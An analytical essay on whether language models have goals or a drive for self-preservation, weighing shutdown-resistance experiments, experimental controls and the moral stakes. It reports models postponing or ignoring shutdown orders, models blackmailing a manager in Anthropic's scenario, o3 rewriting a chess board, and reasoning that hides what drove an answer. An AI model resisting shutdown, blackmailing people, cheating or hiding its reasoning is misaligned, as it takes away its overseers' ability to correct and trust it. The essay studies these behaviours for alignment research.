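Wording mattered as much as it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the command-line tasks without the signature check, models ignored the order 31.1% of the time when it came as a warning that their text budget was nearly used up, but 3.1% of the time when it came from a human overseer. A model trying to avoid being switched off should resist in both cases. Some models treated the budget warning as a deadline, and Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

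In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain all of them. Kimi once found the signature valid and then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't submitted a finished fix. In another 18.5% of the developer-session failures, the model agreed to stop but chose "postpone", which looks like a mistake. None of the reasons named in the analysis was a wish to keep running, though such a wish could lie behind the responses classed as "other" or those that gave no reason.

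### Could there still be a wish to survive?

The evidence for self-preservation is stronger in an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Models read fictional emails revealing that a manager planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and many of them tried to blackmail the manager. As a commenter on the Rajamanoharan and Nanda post points out, most models did so even when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would share their aims, so an unfinished task can't explain the blackmail in that case.

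Anthropic's researchers suspected that a combination of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up was behind the models' behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the researchers had also closed off other ways for the models to reach their goals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that covers this study, rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. It concludes that existing experiments can't distinguish self-preservation from simpler behaviour triggered by the scenario.

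*Survive at All Costs* (2026) defends the opposite reading and links models' risky choices to a "self-preservation characteristic". The experimenters added to each test a sentence stressing the task, the model's own value or its long-term interests. Each kind of sentence led to more risky choices in every model they tested. But the sentence about the task describes fulfilling the mission as the most important thing and doesn't mention survival. If it has the same effect as the other two, the result fits a drive to finish the task at least as well as a drive to survive.

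A better control is to swap the roles. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test by Matteo Migliarini and colleagues in which a model decides whether to replace one piece of software with another. The model is the software in use in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. If it invents costs of switching only when it would be replaced, the facts of the case can't explain why. Even then, it could be playing the part of a threatened machine, a familiar character in the fiction it was trained on.

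Another possibility is to test a model whose preference is already known. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. These models argue against shutdown by listing what would be lost, such as accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. Someone could put one of them through the Google DeepMind test. If it also complied in all 1,000 runs once the instructions were clear, the test couldn't detect self-preservation, and Gemini's perfect score would be no evidence against it. Nobody seems to have tried this. (The list of losses also shows how little stated reasons can settle, since a model that cared only about its task would mention the unfinished work too.)

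To detect a mild preference, researchers would have to let a model choose instead of telling it what to do. They could offer it two equally good ways to finish a task, only one of which ends the session, and swap their order from run to run. A model with no preference should choose each about half the time. If it chose the option that keeps the session running in more than about 53% of 1,000 runs, the result would be hard to attribute to chance.

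### The lesson of the signing chimpanzees

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Enthusiasm lasted until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. The trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing, and his 16-sign "sentence" was little more than repeated demands for an orange.

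They see the same mistakes in work on scheming: too much reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, unclear theories, and language that assumes beliefs and desires. In one study, models gave wrong answers after researchers had told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. In another, researchers reported that models cheated at chess, but their definition of cheating included unexpected moves. Such a move could simply be a bad one. (The claim does hold for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.)

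Their most useful suggestion for the shutdown experiments is to replace the threatening scenario with a mundane one. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, it may waver between them, and nobody would consider that dangerous. For the maths task, a suitable control would be an interruption that leaves the model running. For example, researchers could tell the model that the next request will delete the remaining problems. A model that resisted this as often as it resisted shutdown would be protecting its task, and any extra resistance to shutdown would need another explanation.

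They also anticipate several objections. One is that anecdotes are enough if the aim is to learn what the worst case looks like. A single example of sabotage does prove that a model can do it, but they answer that it doesn't show how often to expect it. Another is that AI improves much faster than chimpanzees do, so a study that waits for every control may be useless by the time it appears. They concede that the comparison with chimpanzees fails on this point, though they think researchers have favoured speed too much.

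They object most firmly to the argument that the stakes are so high that any evidence of scheming should count. They say that the importance of a conclusion shouldn't affect how likely one thinks it is. This is correct, but high stakes can still justify taking precautions against scheming even if one thinks it unlikely. For example, a precaution that costs $1 and prevents a loss of $1,000 is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 0.1%.

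Some later work meets their standards better. The changes to Gemini's instructions, the false orders and the role swap are the kind of controls they ask for.

### How hard does a model try?

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as the willingness to use one's abilities towards a goal, and compare what a model achieves with what its abilities should allow. For example, if separate tests of measuring and stacking blocks suggest that a model could build a tower 20 centimetres high, but it builds one of only 15, it has left some of its ability unused. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed.

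This corrects for the fact that a strong system can do well without much effort, which formal measures of goal-directedness tend to miss. But a model may fall short without being unwilling. Measuring and stacking in the same task may be harder than doing either alone, so a model that can do each separately may not manage both together. The experimenters also choose the goals, so a high score shows commitment to an assigned task and is not evidence about whether the model has goals of its own.

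Researchers can also examine what happens inside an AI system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of how an agent behaves in a grid world with probes of its internal activity. One reason it gives for using both is that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as systems improve, because a model with unwanted goals might behave well when that is useful to it. This concern does not arise with xenobots.

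*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) comes closer to turning a thermostat's dial. A small model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and the experimenters try to change its internal activity so that it accepts shutdown more often but answers other questions as before. They note that a preference for KEEP doesn't show that the model has a motive to preserve itself. Even if the change works, it may affect only how readily the model produces one word. They could test this by making the same change while the model works on the maths task, where accepting shutdown takes a different action.

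### What is different about language models

The safeguards from the earlier cases apply here with little change. Gemini's compliance rate depended on how it was measured, as did the sorting lists' retreats, and researchers had to vary the conditions to separate two interpretations that fit the first result equally well. Null models and studies of the mechanism are as necessary for language models as for xenobots, but they are still too rare.

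However, a language model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people describe what they want, what they fear and how they get their way. It can produce a convincing plea for its life whether or not it wants to live. Heider and Simmel's viewers had to supply the triangle's motives themselves, whereas a language model can state motives for itself. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without becoming one. But a model that is only playing a role can still do damage if its commands are carried out.

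Language models can also state plans, which no biobot or sorting cell can do. This is useful evidence because a researcher can check whether the model then carries out the plan, and whether it changes course when the plan becomes impossible. But the written reasoning can leave out what actually produced an answer. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, a hint often changed a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. (They say in one place that models mentioned the hint 20–30% of the time, and in another that they failed to mention it 20–30% of the time.)

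The most important difference is that a language model can represent an outcome that hasn't happened yet. When Kimi wrote that its fix was complete but not submitted, it described the gap between the present state and the one it was working towards. Xenobots aren't known to represent outcomes in this way, so Okasha's idea of a goal as an inner representation is much easier to apply to a language model. We would still need an experiment on the model's internals to show that the representation drives the behaviour rather than just describing it.

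### Does safety require a real goal?

An AI system that can't be switched off poses the same problem for its operator whether it wants to survive, wants to finish its work or has merely learned to keep going. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) similarly argues that behaviour resembling self-preservation can be a side effect of pursuing ordinary goals, and that engineers should deal with it even if no survival drive causes it. On this view, engineers can predict what a system will do and work on its safety without settling whether it really has goals, as long as its goal-like behaviour is reliable.

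This is right about the immediate danger, but the two readings predict different behavior in situations that nobody has tested. If a model wants to finish its task, it should be easy to switch off afterwards, but not if it wants to survive. The two readings may also call for different precautions, since letting a model save its work before it stops might satisfy the first desire but not the second.

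Commenters on the Rajamanoharan and Nanda post disagree about how much it matters where a model's goal comes from. Some argue that a goal taken from the user's instructions can be overridden by another instruction, whereas a goal that the model carries from one situation to the next would be much harder to control. Others reply that nearly any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, so a model could work this out afresh in each session without any lasting drive. They add that developers could never write an exception for every unwanted behaviour that results.

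Thorstad thinks the second argument needs further assumptions. An agent may have several goals at once, and a goal of respecting what people want could outweigh the advantage of staying on. Experiments are needed to show whether it does so reliably, and in those run so far it usually has. Even GPT-5.6-Sol's 0.3% failure rate on command-line tasks would mean about 30 failures in 10,000 requests to stop, if it held outside the test.

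Safety therefore requires knowing which description of a model's goals will still hold when conditions change, and understanding the mechanism behind the model's behavior helps with this. It doesn't require deciding whether the model has goals in some deeper sense.

A model that passed every test described here and clearly worked to keep itself running would have a goal in the minimal sense, but that wouldn't be enough to give it moral standing. On Singer's view, it would also have to be able to suffer, and on Jaeger's, its goals would still come from people.

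It is unclear what survival would even mean for a language model, since the same model may be running in thousands of other conversations when one ends. The model's own testimony is not much help, because if developers can train a model to plead for its continued operation, the pleading shows that the training worked. But complying with a shutdown doesn't prove that nothing is lost, because a creature might be able to suffer without having any wish to survive. Engineers can therefore learn a good deal from the shutdown experiments about how to control a model, but very little about what moral obligations anyone has to it.

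### Mistakes in both directions

Seeing a goal that isn't there can lead to the wrong remedy. A company that believed its model feared death might spend a year trying to train the fear away when the solution was to write clearer instructions. Exaggerated claims can also damage a research field. After Terrace published his results, funding for ape-language research collapsed, and work on real dangers from AI could lose funding in the same way.

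Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is something people attribute to one another and to machines in particular social settings, not a property of an individual system. They see a political danger in this, because companies have an incentive to encourage the attribution so that blame can pass from the developer to the "agent". If an AI system deletes a customer's files, for example, the company can say "the agent decided to" instead of admitting that it gave the system permission to delete files and didn't test it.

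Missing a goal that is there can do just as much harm. An operator who thinks of an agent as a passive tool will not ask what it might do when something blocks its way. Someone who dismisses each failure to stop as a misunderstanding may keep rewording the instructions long after a more general tendency has become obvious. Attributing every failure to unclear instructions can also shift blame to the customer who wrote them.

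Scientists often prefer the lowest estimate of agency that fits the facts, a rule called Morgan's Canon. Zhang and colleagues object that a low estimate isn't necessarily safe, and that the aim should be accuracy. Their own study overestimated the agency of sorting programs, but the objection is sound. If some future AI system can suffer, treating it as a mere mechanism could be a serious wrong, possibly repeated across millions of copies. Treating a system that can't suffer as if it could might lead people to make real sacrifices for something that has no interests, or to hesitate to switch off a dangerous system because of a plea in its output.
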